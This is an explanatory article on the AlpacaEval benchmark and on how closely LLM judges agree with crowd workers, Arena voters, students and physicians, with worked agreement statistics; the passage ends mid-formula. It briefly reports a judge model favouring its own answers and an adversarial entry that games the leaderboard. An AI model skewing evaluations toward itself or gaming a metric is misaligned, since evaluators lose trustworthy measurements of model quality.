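# AlpacaEval and human judgement: how far automated win rates agree with people, and what scoring only a subsample costs

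## How AlpacaEval turns answers into a win rate

AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark for language models that follow written instructions, such as those behind ChatGPT. A group at Stanford University released it in May 2023. The model being evaluated and a fixed reference model each answer the same 805 instructions, which are of the sort a user might type. A language model acting as judge then picks the better of the two answers to each instruction. The average preference for the evaluated model is its win rate, from 0 to 100%, and a public leaderboard ranks models by win rate.

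No person reads the answers, so the ranking reflects human preferences only as far as the judge's preferences match them. A win rate based on a few dozen instructions can also be off by chance.

### Why a language model does the judging

A short program can mark multiple-choice questions against an answer key, but a prompt like "Tell me something about alpacas" has many different good replies. An older approach scores a reply by its similarity to reference answers written in advance. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that it is hard to collect references diverse enough to cover all the valid replies.

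Showing someone two replies and asking which is better is easier, and for years researchers paid people to do this. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues hired crowd workers at a median of $21 an hour, and evaluating one model on the 805 instructions cost $242. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours of one worker's time, while the benchmark's first GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took 24 minutes. A full run of the current version costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes, so a team that trains a new variant of its model every day can afford to test each one, which it could not do with crowd workers.

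The same documentation recommends AlpacaEval as a quick proxy for human evaluation during development but advises against using it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### One evaluation, step by step

The 805 instructions come from five earlier test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Each instruction is a single message with no follow-up. AlpacaEval's leaderboard page describes them as diverse but mainly simple.

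The evaluated model answers 805 instructions. The reference model's answers come with the software. For each instruction, the program builds a prompt containing the instruction and both answers, and it shuffles the answers because judges tend to favour whichever comes first. The order depends only on the instruction, so every evaluated model's answer appears in the same position for a given instruction. Position can still affect the verdict, but on each instruction it biases the result in the same direction for every model on the leaderboard.

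The judge replies, and the program turns the reply into a number. A 1 means that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer, a 0 that it prefers the reference model's, and two identical answers get one half. The program saves every verdict, so it never pays for the same comparison twice. Finally it averages the numbers. In the notation of Dubois and colleagues:

winrate(m, b) = 100 · E[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

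Here m is the evaluated model, b is the reference model (the "baseline"), x is an instruction, and z_m and z_b are the two models' answers to it. The judge's verdict, f, is a number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all the instructions that users might send. The 805 test instructions are a sample of those, so a win rate has sampling error even when the judge scores the whole test set.

Suppose there were only five instructions and the verdicts were 0.95, 0.55, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.15. Their average is 0.46, so the win rate is 46%. If the judge could only declare a winner, the verdicts would be 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the win rate would be 60%. The evaluated model would look clearly better than the reference instead of slightly worse, because its two narrow wins would count in full.

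By definition, if the two models swap roles, the win rate becomes 100% minus its old value, so the 46% above becomes 54%. It also follows that a model compared with its own answers scores exactly 50%.

### From AlpacaFarm to version 2.0

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for the human annotators whose preferences help to train other models. Dubois and colleagues wanted AlpacaFarm's test set to resemble real use. They could not publish the real requests from the public demo of their Alpaca model for privacy reasons, so they used them as a guide for mixing existing test sets. Their reference model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model about as strong as the models they were training. Their judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, designed to reproduce how people disagree with one another. AlpacaEval dropped this simulated disagreement because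 it only adds noise to a leaderboard. It also raised the limit on answer length from 300 to 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), so its scores are not comparable with AlpacaFarm's.

Version 2.0 followed on 3 January 2024 and changed nearly everything except the instructions.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
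| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's output | an ordering of the two answers | one token that names the better answer |
| Verdict | win or loss | probability between 0 and 1 |

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. The version 2.0 judge has to write one of two labels, and the program records the probability of each label instead of only the label the judge wrote. A verdict of 0.55 is then treated as a near tie, whereas version 1.0 would have counted it as a win.

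The new reference model changed every score. GPT-4's win rate fell from 95.3% against text-davinci-003 to 23.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, and the small Alpaca 7B model's fell from 26.5% to 2.6%. The models themselves had not changed, so a win rate means little unless the reader knows which reference model was used. The change did leave more room to distinguish the strongest models, since GPT-4, Claude and ChatGPT had all scored above 86% against the old reference. It also made GPT-4 Turbo both judge and reference, so the judge now compares every answer with one of its own.

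Since 12 March 2024, the leaderboard's main metric has been the length-controlled win rate, which a fitted regression predicts for the case where the two models' answers are equally long. The unadjusted version 2.0 win rate is still available as the "raw" win rate.

### Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

Chatbot Arena is a public website, later renamed LMArena, where a user sends one instruction to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. It is the largest public source of human comparisons between models, and Dubois and colleagues treat it as a "silver standard" for AlpacaEval to approximate. The votes cover many different pairs of models, so the site needs a way to put all of them on one scale, which the Bradley–Terry model supplies. Each model gets a strength β, and the probability that users prefer model A to model B depends only on the difference:

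P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Multiplying them by 400/ln 10 converts them to the Elo scale used in chess. A 100-point lead then corresponds to a 64% chance of winning a vote.

Arena-Hard works much like AlpacaEval but uses harder prompts. According to *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), its first version has 500 English prompts that a program selected from Chatbot Arena conversations, and its judge writes its own answer before giving a verdict on a five-point scale. The second version has 750 prompts and adjusts for answer length and formatting.

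MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 questions in eight categories, and it tests conversation by asking a follow-up to each question. In its usual form, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 rather than comparing it with a reference model's answer.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest way to compare a judge with a person is to count how often they prefer the same answer. If they pick the same one in 7 of 10 comparisons, their raw agreement is 70%.

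Some of that would happen by chance. Say the judge preferred the evaluated model in 6 of the 10 comparisons and the person did so in 5. If each had dealt out those preferences at random, they would still have agreed half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two have covered:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

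In this case κ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The correction matters most when one model is far stronger than the other. If the judge and the person each prefer the strong model in 9 of 10 comparisons but disagree about which one is the exception, their raw agreement is 80%. Agreement expected by chance is 82%, so kappa is −0.11.

Rank correlations compare two orderings of models and ignore single verdicts. Take four models that people rank A, B, C, D and a judge ranks A, C, B, D. Spearman's rho starts from d, the number of places by which each model moved, here 0, 1, 1 and 0. With n models and no ties, it is

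ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's tau looks at pairs of models instead. It takes the pairs that both lists put in the same order, subtracts those they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, only B and C are reversed, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for an identical one, but rho squares the distances and so punishes a single large misplacement more heavily. If the judge moves D from last to first and leaves the rest alone, tau is 0 and rho is −0.2.

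A judge's agreement with people can differ between single comparisons and rankings. A judge that gets a third of its verdicts wrong at random may still rank models correctly, provided that the models are far enough apart and there are hundreds of instructions over which the errors can cancel. Adding instructions does not correct the errors of a judge that always errs in the same direction.

### AlpacaEval in late 2026

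The leaderboard has not been updated for almost two years. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary entry, dates the last update to 27 December 2024 and calls the leaderboard stale, with no models from 2025 or 2026. The highest score belongs to an adversarial entry built to show that the metric can be gamed. The software has had some maintenance since, including an option added in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge.

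AlpacaEval 2.0's default judge, the GPT-4 Turbo release gpt-4-1106-preview, has been retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives two shutdown dates for it, 26 March and 23 October 2026, and both have passed. A user in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reported that the model was already unavailable after the March date. The GPT-4 release behind version 1.0's judge was also scheduled to shut down in October. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models, but someone with an ordinary account can no longer score a new model under the leaderboard's own conditions. The stored reference answers and the old verdicts on models already listed remain.

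Researchers still report AlpacaEval, mostly in papers on new preference-training methods. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) names the retired GPT-4 Turbo release as its judge, though it takes most of its comparison scores from an earlier paper. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference but uses GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) changes both the judge and the reference, using GPT-4.1-mini to compare each model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. *PLC-DPO* (2026) scores only the first 200 instructions to limit judge fees. Those 200 are not a random sample, and if the file groups instructions by source, they overrepresent some of the five test sets.

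All of these numbers are reported as AlpacaEval results, but few are comparable with one another. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), which uses GPT-4o as judge, states unusually clearly that its win rates are not comparable with those on the leaderboard or in other papers. It adds that the often-quoted correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena holds for the default judge and reference model, not for its own set-up.

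Changing the judge can change the order of models as well as their scores. *LSC-DPO* (2026) reports a rerun of Arena-Hard on a set of published models, with GPT-4.1 as judge. Every model with preference training scored below the model it had started from, the opposite of the pattern on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The paper notes that the new set-up may not be comparable with earlier reports and keeps AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench as its main tests. That choice is defensible, but the disagreement could also be evidence against AlpacaEval.

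OpenAI also plans to shut down the substitutes, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the remaining GPT-4o releases, on 14 January 2027. Lushtaku and colleagues built their software with this problem in mind. It runs AlpacaEval's instructions with any judge, including open-weight models that a researcher can store and run again years later.

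## Agreement with crowd workers, one comparison at a time

AlpacaEval's claimed agreement with people is based on about 20,000 human labels from 2023. Dubois and colleagues collected them for AlpacaFarm through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each label, a worker read an instruction and two answers and chose the better one.

Most of the labels (17,701) compare 22 models with text-davinci-003, with one worker per comparison. Six of the models came from OpenAI, 15 came from AlpacaFarm's own training experiments, and the last was LLaMA 7B, a small model not trained to follow instructions. The models differed a lot in quality, with workers preferring GPT-4's answer to text-davinci-003's 69.8% of the time and LLaMA 7B's only 6.5% of the time. These labels are useful for comparing whole leaderboards but less useful for single comparisons, because when one worker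 disagrees with the judge, nobody can tell whether most people would agree with the worker.

AlpacaEval's published figures for item-level agreement all come from a smaller set of about 650 comparisons, chosen to cover all the models and source datasets. Four workers labelled each one, which gives 2,596 labels.

### The leave-one-out measure

To score a person, the program sets aside one of the four labels and checks whether it matches the majority of the other three. It does this for each label in turn and averages the results over all the comparisons. To score a judge, it replaces the label it set aside with the judge's verdict. Both scores therefore measure how often a choice matches the majority of three workers.

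| Who or what chooses | Agreement with majority (%) | "Bias" | "Variance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, as AlpacaEval 1.0's judge | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.5 | 32.3 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4, with an AlpacaFarm prompt | 66.4 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| One human worker | 65.7 | 0 | 34.3 |
| Claude | 65.3 | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| Rule: always the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 |

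Choosing at random would score 50%. The GPT-4 judge scores 69%, but always picking the longer answer scores 62%, and the ChatGPT judge scores lower than that. With 650 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of between one and two points, so the GPT-4 judge's lead over a single worker is suggestive, and the order of the rows between 65% and 67% means little.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose three workers prefer answer A and one prefers B. Each of the three matches the majority of the others and the fourth does not, so the workers average 75%, while a judge that picks A scores 100%. If the workers split two against two, each disagrees with two of the other three, so the workers score zero, while a judge scores 50% whichever answer it picks. Individual workers are inconsistent and have personal tastes, and both lower their scores.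 A judge can therefore outscore them by following the common preference more consistently, even if its taste is no better than theirs.

### What the project means by "bias" and "variance"

AlpacaEval estimates its "bias" column by running a judge four times on each comparison and measuring how often the judge's most frequent verdict differs from the most frequent human label. The variance is how often a single verdict differs from the majority of the same judge's other three. For people, the variance is 34.3%, which is 100% minus their 65.7% agreement.

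The GPT-4 judge's sampling temperature, which controls how random its output is, is set to zero. Most of the judge's variance of 14.6 therefore probably comes from the order of the answers, which the program shuffles between runs.

In statistics, the bias of an estimate is its average error, which can be positive or negative, and its variance is the average squared distance from its own mean. The project's bias column instead counts errors and ignores their direction, so it doesn't show how far a judge's errors shift the win rate. A judge could be wrong on 28% of comparisons and still produce the right win rate, if half of its errors favoured the evaluated model and half the reference model. If every error favoured the evaluated model, a judge that was wrong on only 10% would inflate the win rate by ten points.

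### How high could a perfect judge score?

Even a judge that always knew the common preference would not reach 100%, because three workers sometimes get it wrong between them. A simple model gives an idea of the limit. Call the answer that most such workers would choose, if enough of them voted, the true preference. Suppose that every worker matches it with the same probability q, independently of the others. The majority of three workers then matches it with probability

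M = q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

and a fourth worker agrees with that majority when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M)

Setting the agreement to the observed 65.7% gives q ≈ 0.74 and M ≈ 0.83, so a perfect judge would score only about 83%. The GPT-4 judge scores 69.2%. If it matches the true preference with probability j, then jM + (1 − j)(1 − M) = 0.692, which gives j ≈ 0.79, compared with 0.74 for a worker and 0.69 for the longer-answer rule.

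More than half of the GPT-4 judge's "bias" of 28.4 could be noise in the human labels. Four labels, with a coin toss to settle two-two splits, are exactly as reliable as three, so the human majority would be wrong about 17% of the time. A judge that made no errors would therefore still show a "bias" of about 17. The documentation says the bias figure is probably an overestimate.

### Were the workers equal and independent?

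Dubois and colleagues tested 34 candidate crowd workers on 25 questions and kept the 16 whose answers matched the authors' own more than 70% of the time. A score on 25 questions has a standard error of about nine points, so the 16 can't have been equally skilled. This matters very little if workers get comparisons at random, because the probability that a label is right is then the workers' average accuracy, and the formulas need only that average.

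Differences in difficulty matter more. Workers could mark an answer as only "slightly better", and they did so for about 18% of labels, although the guidelines asked them to use the option as little as possible. Suppose that some comparisons are pure toss-ups, on which every worker and every judge is right half the time, and that the rest are equally clear. The observed 65.7% and 69.2% then imply the following:

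| Share of toss-ups | Worker matches true preference on the rest | GPT-4 judge matches it on the rest | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 79% | 83% |
| 18% | 77% | 82% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 93% | 72% |

Any variation in difficulty lowers the ceiling, so 83% is the upper end of the range. If half of the comparisons were toss-ups, the GPT-4 judge's 69.2% would be close to the best score anyone could get. The published figures aren't enough to determine which row is closest to the truth, or how much better the judge could have done. Knowing how many of the 650 comparisons split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2 would narrow the range.

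Independence is the weakest assumption. AlpacaEval's maintainers found that their workers tended to favour style, such as length and lists, over factual accuracy. Workers who share a taste agree with each other more often, and the formulas treat this extra agreement as reliability. The "true preference" in the calculation is then the workers' shared taste, and a judge is scored as accurate for matching it. Labels from experts, who can check the facts, are a better test of whether the preferred answer is good.

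The selection of workers also made them more alike. To qualify, they had to agree with the five student authors who wrote the qualification test, on questions where most of those authors agreed with each other. During the project, Dubois and colleagues also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's, and they removed one worker who agreed with it only about half the time, along with that person's labels. The worker was a clear outlier and may well have been clicking at random. Still, removing people for disagreeing with GPT-4 can inflate its measured agreement with those who remain. The effect is probably small, because one worker with an average share of the labels could have lowered the judge's agreement with individual workers by only about a point.

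The validation also used models from early 2023 and answers of at most 300 tokens, so the table provides little evidence of how well a judge does when both answers come from strong models.

### Tuning a judge on Chatbot Arena votes

Later studies mostly compare judges with votes from Chatbot Arena, where each comparison has only one vote. Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, used such votes to search for better judges. They combined 80 prompts, seven open-weight models, four temperature settings and the choice of judging each pair in one order or both, which gave 4,480 possible judges.

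They tried all of these on 400 battles (Arena's word for one comparison with its vote), then the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 battles, and finally the best 400 on 3,548. The search cost about $2,100. They estimate that running every candidate over AlpacaEval with 20 models would have cost about $2.2 million, and the paper's title refers to this difference.

The final test used 3,000 new battles, which a language model had selected because their instructions were specific and fairly demanding. Voters could declare a tie, so there were three possible outcomes and a random guess would be right a third of the time.

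| Judge | Agreement on Arena votes | Agreement on PandaLM's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Always the longer answer | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| PandaLM-7B | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Tuned judge, under 10B parameters | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Tuned judge, under 32B parameters | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Tuned judge, under 72B parameters | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Arena-Hard's judge prompt with GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | not tested |

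PandaLM is an earlier judge, trained on human preferences, with its own labelled test set. The tuned judges' agreement with people is 22 to 31 points higher on that set than on Arena votes, far more than the tuned judges differ from one another on either dataset. Even the longer-answer rule scores 18 points higher on PandaLM's set, the easier of the two. An agreement rate therefore means little without the dataset it came from.

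On Arena votes, the best judges beat that rule by seven or eight points, which is about GPT-4's margin in AlpacaEval's table. The two margins are not strictly comparable, because the Arena comparison counts ties as a third outcome and a rule that always picks a winner gets every tie wrong.

Judges did best when the prompt asked for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer. Judging the two answers in both orders and averaging the results also helped. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, as prompts often do, made agreement worse.

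Salinas and colleagues tuned on item-level agreement instead of rankings because agreement is a less noisy way to tell judges apart. With 6,500 judged comparisons and one default prompt, agreement was 0.48 for a 32-billion-parameter judge and 0.50 for a 72-billion-parameter judge, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. The rank correlations were 0.90 and 0.88, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, far too large to separate the two judges. More comparisons make the agreement estimate more precise but don't raise its expected value, because it is an average over single comparisons.

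### Recent judges and strong models

Lushtaku and colleagues based the default judge in their JudgeArena software on this tuning work. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10, and the software turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. To test the judge, they took the 20 models with the most battles in a 2025 release of Arena votes, and 100 random English instructions for each. They measured agreement between the judge and the voters with Cohen's kappa. The table shows some of the results. The 95% intervals for kappa extend about 0.03 either way, and those for the rank correlation are in brackets.

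| Judge | Kappa | Spearman's rho with voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36–0.91) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) |
| GPT-5.4 nano with AlpacaEval's prompt | 0.11 | 0.73 (0.37–0.91) |
| Skywork Critic 70B, trained as a judge | 0.08 | 0.48 (0.03–0.80) |

These kappas are low. If there are no ties and each side wins half the time, a kappa of 0.17 means 58.5% raw agreement and 0.08 means 54%. AlpacaEval's prompt doesn't explain the low agreement, since GPT-5.4 nano also scored 0.11 with JudgeArena's tuned prompt.

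The researchers then labelled 200 instructions in French and English themselves, and their kappa with the voters was only about 0.2. They write that the judges outperform this figure, but the best judges in their results reach 0.17. With 200 instructions, the standard error of the researchers' kappa is roughly 0.07, so the data don't show that the researchers beat the judges either. Their low kappa suggests that a careful person also has trouble predicting an Arena vote.

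The rank correlations are much higher than the kappas, but their intervals, which come from resampling only 20 models, are so wide that the correlations hardly distinguish one judge from another. Among the Qwen3.5 judges, kappa rises with model size. The smallest judge has the highest rank correlation, but its lead could easily be due to chance.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) used the same release of votes and got higher values for some judges. Five current models judged 4,000 battles between nine systems, seeing each battle in both orders. The median kappa was 0.22. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest, 0.30, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was next with 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, had 0.20, and GPT-6 Luna, run with reasoning off, had 0.05.

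They kept only battles in which the voter named a winner, which raises agreement by removing many of the close calls. But they also let the judges declare ties, and counted a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed after the answers swapped places. This lowers agreement, because each tie counts as a disagreement. Flash-Lite tied on 15% of battles and Luna on 22%. If the left answer wins about as often as the right one, Flash-Lite's kappa works out to roughly 70% agreement on the battles where it named a winner, and Luna's to 54%.

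### Why kappa falls when the models are close

Nearly everyone picks the better answer when the difference is clear, but when both answers are good, the vote depends more on the voter's taste, mood and patience, which no judge can predict from the text.

This can be put into a formula. Let p be the probability that a voter picks the answer most voters would prefer, and j the probability that the judge picks it. If both make their errors independently and each side wins half the time, then

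κ = (2p − 1)(2j − 1)

A judge with j = 0.9 has a kappa of 0.64 when the answers differ enough that p = 0.9, but only 0.16 when they are so close that p = 0.6. In practice j probably also falls for close answers, because small differences are harder for the judge to detect.

AlpacaFarm's workers fit this pattern. With q = 0.74, two of them would agree with each other only about 61% of the time, a kappa of about 0.23. That is near the 0.2 that Lushtaku and colleagues measured for themselves. AlpacaEval's 65.7% agreement sounds much better mostly because it compares each person with a majority of three people, which is less noisy than a single vote.

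Kappa can be low when two models are close, but *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) notes that it also falls when one model wins most of the time. How researchers handle ties also affects it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro agrees with MT-Bench's labels 84.9% of the time when ties are left out, but with a kappa of only 0.51. Raw agreement from one paper can't be compared directly with kappa from another.

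The formula also shows that a single vote per battle isn't enough to separate the judge's errors from the voters'. A flawless judge would get a kappa of 0.17 if voters matched the common preference 58.5% of the time, but so would a judge that was wrong about a third of the time if the voters were as reliable as AlpacaFarm's workers. Comparing judges on the same battles helps a little. The voters can't account for the gap between Luna's 0.05 and Flash-Lite's 0.30, because both judges were compared with the same votes. We still can't tell how much of the gap between 0.30 and 1 is due to the voters.

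Han and Kim ran into this problem when they looked at shared errors. Their three cheaper judges, from three different companies, all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the battles where each named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%. Noisy votes alone could explain the gap, because a voter with unusual taste makes every good judge "wrong" at once. By a rough calculation, voters as noisy as AlpacaFarm's workers would produce a rate of 14 to 17% even if the judges shared no bias. The shared disagreements were also rarer between systems that voters rated further apart, as one would expect if noisy votes caused many of them.

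Noise of that size doesn't explain all the disagreement. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve models judged 1,460 English battles from 2026. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either these voters were much noisier than AlpacaFarm's workers, or all twelve judges shared preferences that many voters did not. Several votes on each battle, like those AlpacaFarm has for its 650 comparisons, would show which explanation is right, but on Arena only the user who wrote the instruction votes.

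## Agreement with expert annotators

AlpacaEval's published agreement figures come from crowd workers, and automated judges may share their preference for style. The following studies compared judges with experts instead. They used other test sets, mostly with harder questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about AlpacaEval.

### Graduate students on MT-Bench

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. Six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA 13B, answered MT-Bench's 80 questions, and 58 people cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. Most were graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers. Each student got at least 20 random questions, on anything from creative writing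 to physics, so many were probably judging outside their own field. They could skip up to five questions, and for some maths and reasoning questions they could look at a reference solution.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties (%) | Agreement without ties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first question | 66 | 85 |
| Two experts, first question | 63 | 81 |
| GPT-4 and an expert, follow-up question | 66 | 85 |
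| Two experts, follow-up question | 67 | 82 |
| Two random choices | 33 | 50 |

GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. The right-hand column leaves out every comparison in which either judge's verdict was a tie. This raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%, but it also removes the hard comparisons, about a third of the total. Based on the published counts, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on only about a third of the excluded first-question comparisons, and two experts agreed on about a quarter. AlpacaEval's judge can't set close comparisons aside, because every instruction counts towards the win rate, so the often-quoted 85% is too optimistic a guide to its verdicts.

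GPT-4 leads the experts by four points on the first question, but this is less than twice the standard error of the lead, and the lead disappears on the follow-up question when ties are counted.

The students' expertise made little difference to how often GPT-4 agreed with them. In the same paper, GPT-4 agreed with ordinary Chatbot Arena users 64% of the time with ties and 87% without, almost the same as with the students. Perhaps the students judged by much the same standards as the public, or perhaps the models were so unequal that almost anyone could tell which was better, since GPT-4's agreement with the students rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

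When a student disagreed with GPT-4, the voting page showed GPT-4's explanation. The students called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and wanted to change their vote in 34%. Some of them had presumably missed a mistake that GPT-4 had identified. But a fluent explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong verdict, and students who agreed with GPT-4 never saw an argument for the other side. The agreement figures are free of GPT-4's influence only if they use the students' first votes.

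### Questions with a correct answer

A judge that prefers a wrong answer to a right one has made an error, regardless of anyone's taste. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 for such errors on ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 verdicts.

One question in the paper asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 gave the correct total, $280, when asked directly. When judging two answers, $115 and $295, it calculated the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared that answer correct. Prompting GPT-4 to solve each problem before judging reduced the failures from 14 to 6, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced them to 3. AlpacaEval 2.0's judge writes a single token, so it can't write out a solution first.

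Zeng, Yu and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023) built LLMBar, a test set of answer pairs in which one answer objectively follows the instruction better. Some pairs are adversarial, with a worse answer that looks attractive. LLM judges performed differently from one another on LLMBar, contrary to what earlier test sets had suggested, and even the best had substantial room for improvement. Better prompts narrowed the gap between LLM judges and people.

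On *JudgeBench* (2024), which uses difficult questions with known answers, GPT-4o picked the right answer in only 56.6% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o used Arena-Hard's judge prompt, in which the judge first writes its own answer.

These models are old, and current ones should make fewer such errors because they solve much harder problems. The bookshop example is a reason not to assume that a model judges a problem as well as it solves it.

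A consistent verdict can still be wrong. When Zheng and colleagues tested pairs of similar answers, swapping their positions left the verdict unchanged for 86% of maths and coding questions, but for only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions. The researchers warn that the maths verdicts were still often wrong. For the writing questions, the two answers may have been equally good.

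### Physicians judging medical answers

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, matched experts to questions far more carefully. They took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, and collected answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence's own system. In 1,156 comparisons across 30 specialties, 149 practising US physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own fields. The physicians rated each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

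The physicians agreed with each other 74 to 77% of the time, counting any two ratings within one point of each other as agreement. Random ratings would agree 52% of the time by that definition. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the dimensions and only 0.09 on verifiability. By the earlier rough calculation, two of AlpacaFarm's crowd workers reach an ordinary kappa of about 0.23. The two kinds of kappa aren't strictly comparable, but specialists comparing strong models in their own field don't seem to agree much more than crowd workers comparing weak ones.

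Some of the physicians' disagreement must be error. Their median time per comparison was 127 seconds, which is very little for reading two detailed answers and rating them on five dimensions, let alone checking facts. Two physicians who strongly prefer opposite answers on accuracy can't both be right, but they can both be right on clinical utility, because one may want a quick recommendation and the other a full list of options. The study has no independently established correct answers, so it can't show how much of the disagreement is error and how much reflects different preferences.

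The three general-purpose models then judged the same comparisons themselves. Feng and colleagues report Kendall's tau between each model's ranking of the four systems and the physicians' ranking, averaged over the five dimensions. Four systems form six pairs per dimension, or 30 in total, so if there were no ties, the averages can be converted back into counts of pairs that the model and the physicians ranked in the same order.

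| Judge | Average tau | Pairs in the physicians' order, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 |
| Several judges combined | −0.07 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 |

The judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence's system was best, but disagreed about the rest. GPT-5.5 scored low as a judge largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last on every dimension. Not every reversed pair is a judge's mistake, though. On accuracy, the physicians hardly separated Gemini from Claude. Gemini's win rate was 2.1 percentage points below its loss rate and Claude's was 1.5 points below, with 95% intervals of about eight points either way. Reversing these two lowers a judge's tau by a third of a point, even though there may be no real difference between them.

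Feng and colleagues also call the judges overconfident, because they gave the winning systems larger margins than the physicians did. Greater consistency alone could produce larger margins. Suppose most physicians would prefer system A's answer to every question, but each individual rating goes the other way 30% of the time. A's margin (wins minus losses) would be 40 points from the physicians and 100 from a judge that always chose the answer most physicians prefer.

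Experts may share some of the crowd workers' preference for longer answers. On accuracy and completeness, each of the four systems won more often than it lost when its answer was longer. This doesn't prove a bias, because longer medical answers may contain more correct and useful information.

OpenEvidence recruited the physicians and ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it contacted completed the evaluation. The authors have no affiliation with the company. Its role casts more doubt on the finding that its product won than on the comparison between physicians and judges, since both saw the same answers. But an earlier study that Feng and colleagues discuss found general-purpose tools ahead of OpenEvidence on several dimensions. In that study, 12 physicians from one institution scored answers one at a time against a rubric. The expert ranking that a judge should reproduce therefore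 depends on which experts rate the answers and how they rate them.

### A test for replacing an annotator

Deciding whether a judge is good enough to use takes more than a kappa or an agreement percentage. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a pass-or-fail test of whether a researcher could use the judge in place of one of the annotators. The test needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 labelled items.

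The researcher sets one annotator aside. For each item, the judge and that annotator compete to match as many of the remaining annotators as possible, and a draw counts in favour of both. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the judge wins or draws, and ρ_h the same share for the annotator. The judge beats this annotator if a t-test shows, at the 5% level, that

ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

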